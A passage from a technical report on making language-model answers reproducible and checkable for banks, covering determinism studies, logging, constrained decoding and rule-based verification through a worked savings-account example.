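Yuan and colleagues reduced the variation by using FP32, a 32-bit format that stores numbers more precisely. The order of the additions still varied, but the differences were usually too small to reverse a near tie, and only 2.2% of the 500 problems produced different text. Unlike batch-invariant kernels, FP32 also helps when the hardware changes. It needs about twice as much memory and time as BF16, so they proposed LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. LayerCast needed 34% less memory than full FP32, and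 fewer than 3.4% of problems diverged. Neither method guarantees identical text. At a divergence rate of 2% or 3%, a bank with a million conversations a year would be unable to reproduce thousands of its answers on another server.

### IBM's comparison of five models on bank tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three tasks to find out which are reproducible enough for financial firms. In the first task, the model answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using passages that a search system had retrieved. In the second, it turned a request in plain English into a database query. In the third, it wrote a short message to a client. They ran each model on each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. They counted two outputs as the same only if every character matched.

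The table gives the percentage of identical outputs, first at temperature zero and then at 0.2.

| Model | Document questions | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 / 56.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 / 25 | 100 / 100 | 87.5 / 87.5 |
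| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 31.3 | 12.5 / 12.5 |

The difference between tasks is probably the most useful result. Four of the five models wrote identical database queries even at a temperature of 0.2, but none wrote identical answers to the document questions at that temperature. A query for the total of all transactions is short and can be written in few natural ways, while a bank's main risks can be described in many. The savings assistant has to do both kinds of task. It must look up a balance and a rate, which it could do with a standard query, and then explain the charge in its own words.

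Khatchadourian and Franco used the differences between models to sort them into tiers. They rated the two small models as fully compliant and suitable for all regulated tasks, and called GPT-OSS-120B "non-compliant". They attributed its variation to "an emergent property of model architecture" at that size. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Sixteen runs are too few to establish that a model always gives the same output. The study's own 95% confidence interval for a score of 16 out of 16 runs from 80.6% to 100%. With a perfect score, the formula for the lower limit reduces to

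$$\frac{n}{n+z^2} = \frac{16}{16+1.96^2} = 0.806$$

where *n* is the number of runs and *z* is the standard value for 95% confidence. A model that gave its usual answer only nine times in ten would still do so in all 16 runs about 19% of the time, since 0.9<sup>16</sup> is 0.185. The results at 0.2 also look noisy. Qwen's answers to the document questions matched 56% of the time when it handled one request at a time, 94% with four at once and 56% again with 16. The small sample does not explain away GPT-OSS-120B's poor score, however, because its interval of 3.5% to 36.0% is far below 80.6%. That model really did vary more on the system IBM used.

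But the study cannot show that size was the reason, because each of the five models came from a different developer. Qwen also ran on a local machine, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, unlike the two top scorers, and the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that this alone could increase the variation.

Other tests contradict the claim about size more directly. Qwen3-235B has almost twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, yet it gave 1,000 identical answers once Thinking Machines had changed the kernels. The vLLM project has validated its reproducible mode on GPT-OSS-120B itself. In Xin and colleagues' test of server load, the smaller model's wording changed more often than the larger model's. It seems more likely that IBM measured a combination of model and serving system, and that a different system could have produced another ranking.

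Small models' outputs can vary too. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the IBM study's perfect scorers, was also one of the four models that Yuan and colleagues tested. When they changed the hardware and batch size, its accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 0.83 percentage points in BF16, so some of its answers must have changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated exactly at temperature zero, about 9% of the outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were distinct, as were about 24% of those from GPT-4o mini.

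The other top-scoring model, Granite, is IBM's own, which is a reason to want an independent test before a bank chooses a model based on these results. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison on the same bank tasks. IBM's involvement does not make the results wrong, especially as Qwen did equally well and the code and records are public.

Khatchadourian has continued the work himself and has become more cautious. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined the decisions an AI agent reached and the tools it used along the way. Qwen2.5-7B made the same decision in all eight trials on each of 50 compliance cases, but on only 47 of 50 cases about faulty data. He pointed out that agreement in a limited number of trials does not prove that future runs will match. He also noted that model family, prompts and supplier settings varied together, so the study could not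 separate their effects. In the later *DFAH-Bench*, he wrote that such differences prevented him from ranking model architectures.

The number of trials affects these scores too. Suppose a model gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that *k* trials all agree is 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> + 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 73% for three trials and 43% for eight. A supplier could make its model look much more consistent by running fewer trials.

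The IBM study's legal premise is also weak. Khatchadourian and Franco write that regulators "demand proof that repeated runs produce identical outputs", but they cite no rule requiring such proof, only the general statements described earlier. Varying wording would make a model "non-compliant" only if a rule required the firm to regenerate the same text, and a duty to document outputs doesn't require that.

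The study also did not measure whether the answers were right, as Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge. A model that always quoted a charge of £320 could therefore reach their top tier even if that figure were wrong.

### What a firm gains from exact reproducibility

Exact reproducibility is still useful to a firm that can get it, because an auditor who doubts a stored transcript can rerun the request and compare the two outputs character by character. If someone has altered the transcript, the outputs will differ. For this check to work, the firm has to keep the same model, software, settings and type of GPU available for as long as the records matter, and suppliers of hosted models may withdraw a version long before then.

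Exact reproducibility also makes faults easier to find. If the savings assistant wrongly quotes £320, an engineer can reproduce the mistake, then change one thing at a time until it disappears. Removing a confusing paragraph from the bank's list of charges might correct the figure. Without exact reproducibility, the figure might have changed anyway because the server was less busy, and the engineer could close the case without fixing anything.

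Reproducibility also helps the bank test changes to the assistant. Suppose the bank rewrites the assistant's instructions and compares its answers to 1,319 questions before and after. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, 33 of Qwen3-30B's answers changed when only the load changed. Similar background variation could hide a small improvement or make a harmless edit look damaging. With a reproducible system, the bank would know that its edit had caused every difference.

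However, a reproducible test shows only one of the answers a model might give. If the probabilities of £78.90 and £80 are almost tied, the test may always produce £78.90, while customers on a different server get £80. To measure a model's accuracy, Yuan and colleagues recommend running it many times above temperature zero and reporting the average and its margin of error, if researchers have enough computing time. They recommend greedy decoding in FP32 for those who can run a test only once. A bank could use repeated runs to find out what can go wrong and then reproducible ones to investigate why.

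A reproducible answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their formal definition of determinism while producing the wrong tokens.

Their definition covers only requests with the same prompt, so it doesn't cover two customers who ask the same question in different words. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, altering the input raised the share of distinct outputs at temperature zero from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini, and from 9% to 27% for the small Llama model. Some of the altered inputs may have required a different answer, and the outputs could differ only in wording. But a bank that gets exact reproducibility would still have to test reworded questions separately.

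### What to log when replay is impossible

Most firms that use a hosted model cannot count on reproducing an answer, so they need a record they can use to explain it without running the model again. Khatchadourian sets out a protocol for recording financial agents, and the IBM study kept similar records of its software, settings and source documents. For the savings assistant, their approach would require roughly the following.

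| What the bank logs | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Whether the customer mentioned an illness several messages earlier |
| The dated model version and any system fingerprint | Whether the supplier had changed something since the last correct answer |
| The assistant's instructions, with a version number | Whether they told the model about the waiver |
| The settings the software actually sent | Whether the request included a temperature of zero |
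| Every look-up, with its inputs and the content it returned | Whether the model received the right balance, rate and list of charges |
| Errors and repeated attempts | Whether the assistant answered after a look-up had failed |
| The model's raw output and the text on the customer's screen | Whether other software altered the reply |

With such a log, the bank could tell whether the £320 came from an outdated list of charges or from the model misreading the right list. It would correct the list in the first case and change the model or its instructions in the second.

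Khatchadourian's software was supposed to send Anthropic's models a temperature of zero, and it logged "zero", but the requests did not include a temperature. The results therefore came from the models' default settings. A firm should record the request it actually sent, as well as what the developer meant to send.

The software also supplied a default decision when it could not find a valid one in the model's reply. For compliance cases, the default was "investigate". The log did not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model had made, so an apparently consistent model might just have been failing in the same way each time. When the decision changed between trials, the software rewrote the log and left the look-up results blank, even though these were the cases where an investigator would most have wanted to see them.

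Some firms store only a hash of each document, a short code that changes if the document does. A hash can reveal that the list of charges has changed since the customer's conversation, but not what the list used to contain, so the bank also needs to keep the old list. It should also record an empty search result differently from a missing one, because "the search found no waiver" and "nobody saved the search result" would lead an investigator to different conclusions.

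With a full log, the bank can replay a case in a limited way. It can give the model the stored balance and list of charges instead of today's, and see whether it makes the same mistake. Khatchadourian warns that stored results may not be enough if the model asks for something different the second time, so the bank has to decide in advance how the test should respond to such requests.

The log of one conversation cannot show whether the model rarely states the wrong charge or does so to one customer in ten. To estimate the rate, the bank can send the stored conversation to the model many times and count the mistakes. If the supplier has since replaced the model, the count will apply to the new version, and the bank may be unable to find out how often the old one misinformed customers.

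## Forcing answers into a fixed format

Constrained decoding restricts an answer while the model is writing it, whereas a log can show the reason for the savings assistant's £320 quote only after the customer has read it. At each step, software blocks every token that would break a required format, so the finished output has to come from a set of outputs the bank defined in advance.

The bank defines the format in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields and values an output may contain. Most schemas describe JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange labelled values. The assistant might have to produce `{"penalty_days": 90}` instead of a paragraph. The only permitted values would be 90 and, for customers who qualify for the waiver, 0. Ordinary code would then calculate and display the charge.

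### How the software finds the permitted tokens

Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as each character arrives. A state represents a position in the format, such as "inside a number, after the decimal point". *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives an example with a format for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the software blocks only "A". If the model chooses ".2", the number has its decimal point, so the software now also blocks "." and ".2", leaving "42" and "1".

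To block a token, the software sets its score to minus infinity, which the softmax function turns into a probability of zero. The permitted tokens share out the rest in proportion. If *V* is the set of tokens permitted in the current state, the new probability of a token *i* in that set is

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j}$$

The model chooses a token from these, the automaton moves to its next state, and this repeats until the output is complete. Engineers call the pattern of blocked tokens a mask. A token is permitted only if a valid output can still follow it, according to *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), so the model cannot reach a point where every token is blocked.

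Formats are defined in characters, but models write tokens, and a token can cross from one part of a format into the next. In another of Willard and Louf's examples, the token "oo(" both finishes the name "foo" and opens a bracket. The software therefore has to follow every character of a token through the automaton before permitting it. A simple program would do this for the whole vocabulary at every step. Willard and Louf's program, Outlines, does this once in advance and stores a list of permitted tokens for each state, so each step needs only a quick look-up.

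JSON makes this harder because it allows lists inside lists to any depth. The software has to keep track of which brackets are still open, and there are infinitely many combinations, so it cannot prepare a list of allowed tokens for each. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) shows that most tokens can be checked from the current position alone. With a Llama 3.1 model, only 1,134 of about 128,000 tokens depended on the open brackets, and a further step reduced that to 120. XGrammar checks these as the model writes, while the GPU computes the scores. It also works with bytes, the units in which computers store text, because some tokens contain only part of a character. Dong and colleagues measured it running up to 100 times as fast as earlier programs. vLLM and SGLang, the two serving programs with reproducible modes, both include engines of this kind (*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight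 LLMs*, 2026).

The guarantee applies only to outputs that the model finishes. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. A length limit probably cut off some of the remaining 7.8% before the closing bracket.

### Valid answers that are wrong

Suppose a customer with no illness asks the savings assistant about an early withdrawal. The model has written the field name `penalty_days` and must now supply the value. It gives 90 a probability of 0.55 and 0 a probability of 0.20. The other 0.25 belongs to tokens the schema does not permit, such as "ninety" or "three". After masking, the two permitted values have to share the whole probability:

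$$\frac{0.55}{0.75} = 0.73 \qquad \frac{0.20}{0.75} = 0.27$$

The output will always fit the schema. But if the software samples, the assistant will wrongly tell about 27% of such customers that they owe nothing, compared with 20% without the mask. Without the mask, a quarter of the outputs would have been unusable, but the bank's code could have rejected them and passed those customers to staff. The mask turns those outputs into normal-looking answers, about one in four of which is false.

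*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot make the right answer less likely if the schema permits that answer and the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same. The example is consistent with this, as the chance of a correct 90 rises from 0.55 to 0.73. However, the proof assumes that an unusable answer is no better than a wrong one. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a bank would usually prefer an error it can see to a false statement that reaches a customer.

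Verma (2026) found something similar in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which tested models on calling software tools, as an assistant does when it looks up a balance. Without constraints, 84.5% of Qwen3-8B's calls were in a valid format and 52% were correct. With a schema, every call was valid but only 57.5% were correct. If the schema left the other calls unchanged, only about a third of the 15.5% it made valid were correct. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and adding the schema left their accuracy at about 55%.

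Verma also measured how often the models refrained from calling a tool when none was suitable. Mistral-7B refrained only 46% of the time. An assistant with this fault could issue a correctly formatted withdrawal request for a customer who had only asked a question.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also change which valid answer the model is more likely to give. Suppose the schema permits two answers, "No charge" and "90 days' interest", and the model starts with "No" with a probability of 0.6 and "90" with a probability of 0.4. When it starts with "No", it usually continues with "No answer is possible without more details", which the schema does not permit. Only 10% of continuations after "No" would be valid, compared with 90% after "90".

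The software permits both tokens, since each can begin a valid answer. It therefore lets the model choose "No" 60% of the time, and then blocks everything except "charge". To respect the model's own preferences among valid answers, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that a valid continuation follows:

$$P(\text{No} \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} = 0.14$$

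The assistant would then answer "No charge" 14% of the time instead of 60%. Greedy decoding makes the error worse because it always picks the more probable first token, which is "No", so the assistant would tell every such customer that there was no charge.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with a real model, Mixtral. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a format that allowed any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. The model chose its first digit without taking this restriction into account, and whenever it chose 0, it had to write four more zeros. With this format, only 30% of its strings ended in 1, although eight of the permitted strings did.

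The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely and retry until the output is valid. This leaves the relative probabilities of the valid answers unchanged. In the savings example, 42% of answers would be valid, so the bank would need 2.4 attempts on average. With a long or unusual format, however, almost every attempt might fail.

Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims for the correct probabilities without discarding as much. Their algorithm starts with ordinary masking. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed and uses this to correct the weights for the next attempt. After generating "No charge", for instance, it would have recorded that most continuations of "No" were invalid, and would choose "No" less often.

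They proved that the weights eventually become exact, but convergence can be slow. The algorithm beat ordinary masking on one programming problem, where 1,588 of its 2,000 attempts were correct compared with 12 under masking, but did worse on another, with 69 correct attempts to masking's 363. Its first attempt is also no better than masking, because it has nothing to learn from yet. That limits its value to a bank, which sends each customer one reply and rarely receives exactly the same conversation twice. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on, so that the model itself adapts to the format.

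A simpler option for the bank is to add "I need more information" to the permitted answers. The model could then write something close to what it would have written without the mask, so the mask would remove much less. Leaving out an option the model needs can also prevent an assistant from using tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* points out that if a JSON schema is active throughout, the model cannot write the tags with which some systems start a tool call. The assistant could not then look up the customer's balance, but it would still have to supply a number to satisfy the schema.

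### What the available products support

A schema is useful only if the software enforces all of it. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether software does this. They collected 9,558 schemas, most from real software projects, and used the 8,950 they judged neither too easy nor too hard. They compared four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, XGrammar and Outlines) with the structured-output services of OpenAI and Google. The open-source engines ran a small Llama model with greedy decoding and wrote one output for each schema. A schema counted as covered if the engine accepted it and the output was valid.

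The table gives the percentage of schemas covered in four of the eight collections tested. "No engine" means the Llama model had the schema in its prompt but no mask.

| Schemas | No engine | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
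| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |

OpenAI's figures are low mostly because its service rejected most of the GitHub schemas. For the schemas it accepted, at least 92% of its outputs were valid. Outlines often exceeded the time limits set by Geng and colleagues, which were 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to write the output.

In a separate test of 45 groups of schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 groups, while Guidance did so in only one. Guidance failed to compile some schemas in 25 groups, compared with three for XGrammar. For a firm with legal duties, a schema that fails to compile is the smaller problem, because a developer notices it before any customer does. An engine that accepts a list of permitted values but doesn't enforce it gives false assurance. The bank can protect itself by running each finished output through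 an ordinary JSON validator.

These results are from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. Guidance came out best, but the benchmark is also in the Guidance project's own code repository. Most of the tests are more complex than what a bank needs. The savings schema has so few fields that Geng and colleagues would have left it out as too easy.

Constrained decoding does not have to be slow. Geng and colleagues tested its speed on a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model took about 16 milliseconds per token without constraints, 27 to 30 with llama.cpp and 30 to 47 with Outlines, but only 6 to 10 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than the unconstrained model because it skips the model when only one continuation is permitted. For example, when the output reaches a compulsory field name, the software can fill in the whole name itself. Verma's more recent test of vLLM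 found that a JSON schema slowed two models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

### Whether a fixed format harms reasoning

A bank might accept a small delay but not more mistakes, and *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warned that a fixed format might cause them. The paper compared models' answers to school mathematics problems in plain text and in JSON with set fields. In JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76% to 49% and Llama 3 8B's from 75% to 49%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 89%. A fixed format helped on some classification tasks, where the model only had to pick a label.

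Those falls occurred when models were instructed to write JSON, without a mask. Tam and colleagues also tested "JSON mode", an early product that guaranteed valid JSON but not the developer's chosen fields. In one task, joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it gave its answer before working anything out. The loss was much smaller with a newer OpenAI service that enforces the developer's full schema. GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on the mathematics problems with the schema, compared with 94.6% in plain text, and did slightly better with the schema than in plain text on the last-letter task.

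The company behind Outlines, which sells structured generation, published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. In it, Kurt pointed out that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He wrote clearer prompts and reran three of the tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured answers then did slightly better than unstructured ones on all three, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letter task. An independent post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), agreed that the original study had major flaws but concluded that structured outputs can reduce performance in other cases.

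Lee and colleagues later separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask by giving six open models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost little or no accuracy from the request alone. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, another structured format, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

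Verma reached the opposite conclusion, that the harm comes mainly from the mask rather than from asking for JSON. Asking three open models for JSON changed their accuracy on school mathematics by only a few points, and two of them improved. Adding the mask then lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3, from 80.5% to 55.2%. Yet when Geng and colleagues had tested the same Llama model on problems from the same collection, it scored 80.1% without a mask and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the engine. Because the model and type of problem were the same, a difference this large must come from the schema, prompt or engine. A bank therefore cannot rely on a published figure for its chosen model and has to test its own combination of model, schema, prompt and engine.

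Two studies also disagree about Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues found no loss in competition mathematics, whereas Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reported a fall in accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%. The schemas were very different. Lee and colleagues asked for the reasoning and the answer, while Fan asked for an account of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the result. Many of Haiku's outputs in Fan's study reached the length limit before they were complete. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy with the same schema. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a net loss of only seven answers out of 133.

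Most of these results make sense if format requirements reduce accuracy by leaving the model less room to reason. Fan's most extreme case supports this. When GPT-4o mini had to submit its answer straight away through a tool call, it wrote no working and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The most effective remedies let the model reason before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues let each model answer freely and then had it convert the answer to the required format. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, though the method used roughly twice as many tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does this in a single pass, switching the mask on only when the model has finished reasoning. When the mask is limited this way, Nguyen and colleagues' proof applies, and in their tests on open models constrained answers did at least as well as unconstrained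 ones.

The savings assistant's sums are easier than any of these problems, and a current reasoning model reasons through a question before writing the JSON. A badly designed schema is the more likely danger. If `penalty_days` comes before any field for reasoning about the customer's health, a model without hidden reasoning will generate the number first and may then write an explanation to fit it.

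### Which duties a fixed format can meet

Constrained decoding suits rules about what an output must contain. If every record of a conversation about charges must include the account type, the number of penalty days and whether the customer mentioned an illness, a schema can require all three fields. The bank should still use code to fill in anything it already knows, such as the account type, because a model will put something in a required field whether or not it is true.

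The method also suits decisions with a short list of permitted outcomes. If `penalty_days` can only be 0 or 90 and the bank's code calculates the charge, this customer's charge can only be £0 or £78.90. If the schema instead let the model enter any number as the charge, £320 would also be valid. So the bank gains most when it asks the model only for the few facts that depend on the conversation and leaves everything else to code.

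Prescribed wording is simpler still, because the bank doesn't need a language model to produce it. A schema can define a field with only one permitted text, and an engine like Guidance could write most of it without running the model. Ordinary code can also add the lawyers' exact text to the reply after the model has finished, whichever engine or model the bank uses. The client messages in the IBM study, which had to carry a set disclaimer, could have received it this way. Firms can therefore handle most rules about set wording separately from the rest of the answer.

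The same technique would prevent the assistant from leaving out the waiver. Whenever the assistant quotes a charge for early withdrawal, the code could add: "There is no charge if you have been diagnosed with a terminal illness." This requires the code to detect that the conversation is about early withdrawal. If it relies on the model to label the topic, a wrong label will leave the sentence out. The bank could avoid this by adding the sentence to every reply about fixed-term accounts, though some replies would then be repetitive. Even when the sentence appears, the model might contradict it elsewhere in the reply, for example by telling a terminally ill customer that the waiver does not apply to them.

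The method gives the least control over explanations. A schema can require an `explanation` field and limit its length, but nearly every token is valid inside a free-text field, as Dong and colleagues observed when they designed XGrammar's storage, so the mask blocks almost nothing. The assistant could correctly set `penalty_days` to 90 and then explain that the customer will lose the whole year's interest of £320, and the output would pass every format check.

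The bank could remove the free text and have code choose among approved replies. But a stock reply may not answer a customer who asks whether it would be cheaper to wait until the term ends, or why a waiver that covered their husband does not cover them. To let the model explain such things in its own words, the bank needs a rule layer, which is separate software that checks the model's words against the account and the bank's policy before the customer sees them.

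## Rule layers that check or replace the model's answer

A rule layer can check, block or replace what the model writes. How much it has to do depends on how much freedom the bank gives the savings assistant. The bank could limit the assistant to choosing among replies that staff have approved, have it gather facts while code makes the decision, or let it answer in its own words, with each answer checked before the customer sees it.

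### Choosing among approved answers

Customer service software used approved answers long before it used language models. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. One component sorts the customer's message into a fixed set of intents, such as closing an account, and another follows a script to pick the reply from a closed list. A language model can do the sorting, so that customers can ask in their own words and still get replies from the same list.

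For the savings question, three replies might be enough. One would give the charge and mention the waiver, one would explain how to claim the waiver, and one would pass the customer to a member of staff. Code would fill in the amount. Because the model could give only these replies, a lawyer could read them all before customers see them.

The model can still choose the wrong reply, but the bank can limit the harm by making each reply true for anyone who might receive it. If the reply about the charge always mentions the waiver, a terminally ill customer who gets it by mistake still learns that they may owe nothing.

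Rebedea and colleagues call such systems rigid and note that designing and updating them takes a lot of human work. A customer whose question is not on the list has to wait for a member of staff.

### Letting code make the decision

The bank can allow more varied conversations if it separates the language from the decision. The model talks to the customer and records the facts that matter, and code applies the bank's rule to them. Let *E* mean that the customer is withdrawing before the end of the term, *T* that they have a terminal diagnosis, and *d* the number of days' interest they lose. In logic, the withdrawal rule is

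$$E \land \lnot T \Rightarrow d = 90$$

$$E \land T \Rightarrow d = 0$$

$$\lnot E \Rightarrow d = 0$$

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". The charge is the balance times the interest rate times *d*/365, which comes to £78.90 for the customer in the example if *T* is false.

Exactly one of the three lines applies to each combination of *E* and *T*, so the same facts always produce the same charge, however the customer words the question. Lenders also value this consistency in rule-based credit decisions.

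Any remaining error comes from the facts. The balance, rate and dates are in the bank's records, so the model only has to supply *T*. If the customer has not mentioned their health, the model can record "unknown", and the code can reply with both outcomes, which are nothing if the customer has a terminal diagnosis and £78.90 otherwise.

This design controls the charge but not what the model writes about it, so the bank still has to check any explanation in the model's own words.

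### Checking an answer the model writes freely

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a product for this called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by its developers (An, Bayless and colleagues), explains how it works. A firm uploads a policy document, and the software splits it into passages. A language model turns the statements in each passage into variables and rules, and the software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. Staff can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them.

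In the product's notation, the bank's main rule might be:

`(=> (and isEarlyWithdrawal (not hasTerminalDiagnosis)) (= penaltyDays 90))`

When the assistant writes an answer, three language models each translate the conversation into premises (the circumstances it assumes) and claims (the conclusions it draws). By default, the translations must all agree in meaning, or the product reports that the text is ambiguous. It then passes the claims to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical formulas true.

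For each claim, the solver looks for a situation where the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If none exists, the claim must be true, and the product labels it Valid. If one exists, the solver looks for another situation where they hold and the claim is true. If it finds one, the product labels the claim Satisfiable, meaning that the answer could be right or wrong depending on something it leaves out. If it finds none, the label is Invalid. The savings example gives the following results.

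| The assistant's answer | Premises | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| You will lose 90 days' interest. | *E* | *d* = 90 | Satisfiable |
| Unless you have a terminal diagnosis, you will lose 90 days' interest. | *E*, ¬*T* | *d* = 90 | Valid |
| You will lose the whole year's interest. | *E* | *d* = 365 | Invalid |
| Because of your diagnosis, there is no charge. | *E*, *T* | *d* = 0 | Valid |

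The check catches both the £320 mistake and the missing waiver. The solver shows why the answer in the top row is only Satisfiable by giving a scenario in which the customer is terminally ill and owes nothing. The bank's software can send that scenario to the model and prompt it for a better answer.

A solver can also find mistakes that language models overlook. An and colleagues describe a visitor over 65 who has $35.40 and asks whether that will cover low-season admission to a park. A chatbot answers no. Admission comes to $35.75 with the usual senior discount, the processing fee and tax, but the visitor can also buy credits at a reduced price. Using the credits shrinks the discount but brings the total down to $35.34, which the visitor can afford. The solver found this combination, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

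### Errors in the two translations

The solver's reasoning is sound, but it applies only to translations of the policy and the model's answer. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the result will be right if the translation is right, but the translation may contain errors. A proof therefore shows only that the translated claim follows from the translated policy. If either translation is wrong, the answer the customer reads may still conflict with the original policy, which decides what they owe.

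Exceptions can produce contradictory rules when software translates the policy. Suppose the bank's document states the 90-day charge on one page and the waiver on another, and the model produces two rules, *E* ⇒ *d* = 90 and *T* ⇒ *d* = 0. For a terminally ill customer who withdraws early, *d* would have to be both 90 and 0. An and colleagues found a similar conflict in Ryanair's refund policy, which states that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but lists exceptions elsewhere. When a chatbot correctly answered that a passenger who had been denied boarding could have a refund, the product labelled the answer Impossible and displayed the two conflicting rules. The product checks for contradictions first because any claim follows logically from contradictory assumptions.

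A contradiction at least alerts the bank. If the translation omits the waiver, there is no contradiction, and the product will label "You will lose 90 days' interest" Valid for every customer. The product links each rule to the sentences that support it, so a careful reader could notice that the waiver has no rule. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* explains that firms can also test the rules separately from the translation of answers. Since June 2026, the software has been able to automatically work out what changes a policy needs to pass a firm's tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). But this process could still miss the omitted waiver if none of the tests involves a terminally ill customer.

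*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, Stanford) measures how well current models translate rules into logic. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. The two logical versions agreed for only 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. Automatic repairs raised this to between 78% and 95%. The rules whose versions still disagreed after repair often contained exceptions, or thresholds that depended on another condition.

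A rule could also pass the agreement check and still be inaccurate. Another language model judged that about 16% of the rules that passed had drifted from the original meaning, although Amrollahi and colleagues warn that this model was unreliable on legal text. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the final translation will also lack it, so the two logical versions will match.

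Taking a vote among translations has the same weakness. Acar and Goldweber of AWS tested it on cloud security requirements in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026). In 5 of the 20 cases that experts reviewed, the most popular translation was unsafe to enforce because it did not guarantee what the requirement intended. Their own method, which compares how strict the candidates are, chose a safe translation in all 20. In a larger set of 152 cases, they found three unsafe choices and said there could be more.

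The assistant's answers can also be mistranslated. In one example from AWS, one translation of "5%" is 5 and another is 0.05. The product would detect that disagreement, but it cannot detect an error that all three models make. Suppose a customer mentions bad news from the hospital, and the assistant replies that they will lose 90 days' interest. If the translations omit the customer's health, the result is Satisfiable and the bank can hold the answer back. If all three wrongly record that the customer has no terminal diagnosis, the result is Valid, with a confidence score of 1.0.

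The assistant can also introduce a false premise itself. If it writes "As you are in good health, you will lose 90 days' interest", the conclusion follows from the premise, so the product could approve it even if the customer never mentioned their health. The bank would need a separate check that each premise came from the customer or its own records.

A checker can examine the wrong text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested a checker that combined GPT-4.1 with a solver. The checker wrongly passed 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 altered the text when handing it over instead of copying it. Using ordinary code to copy the text avoids this risk.

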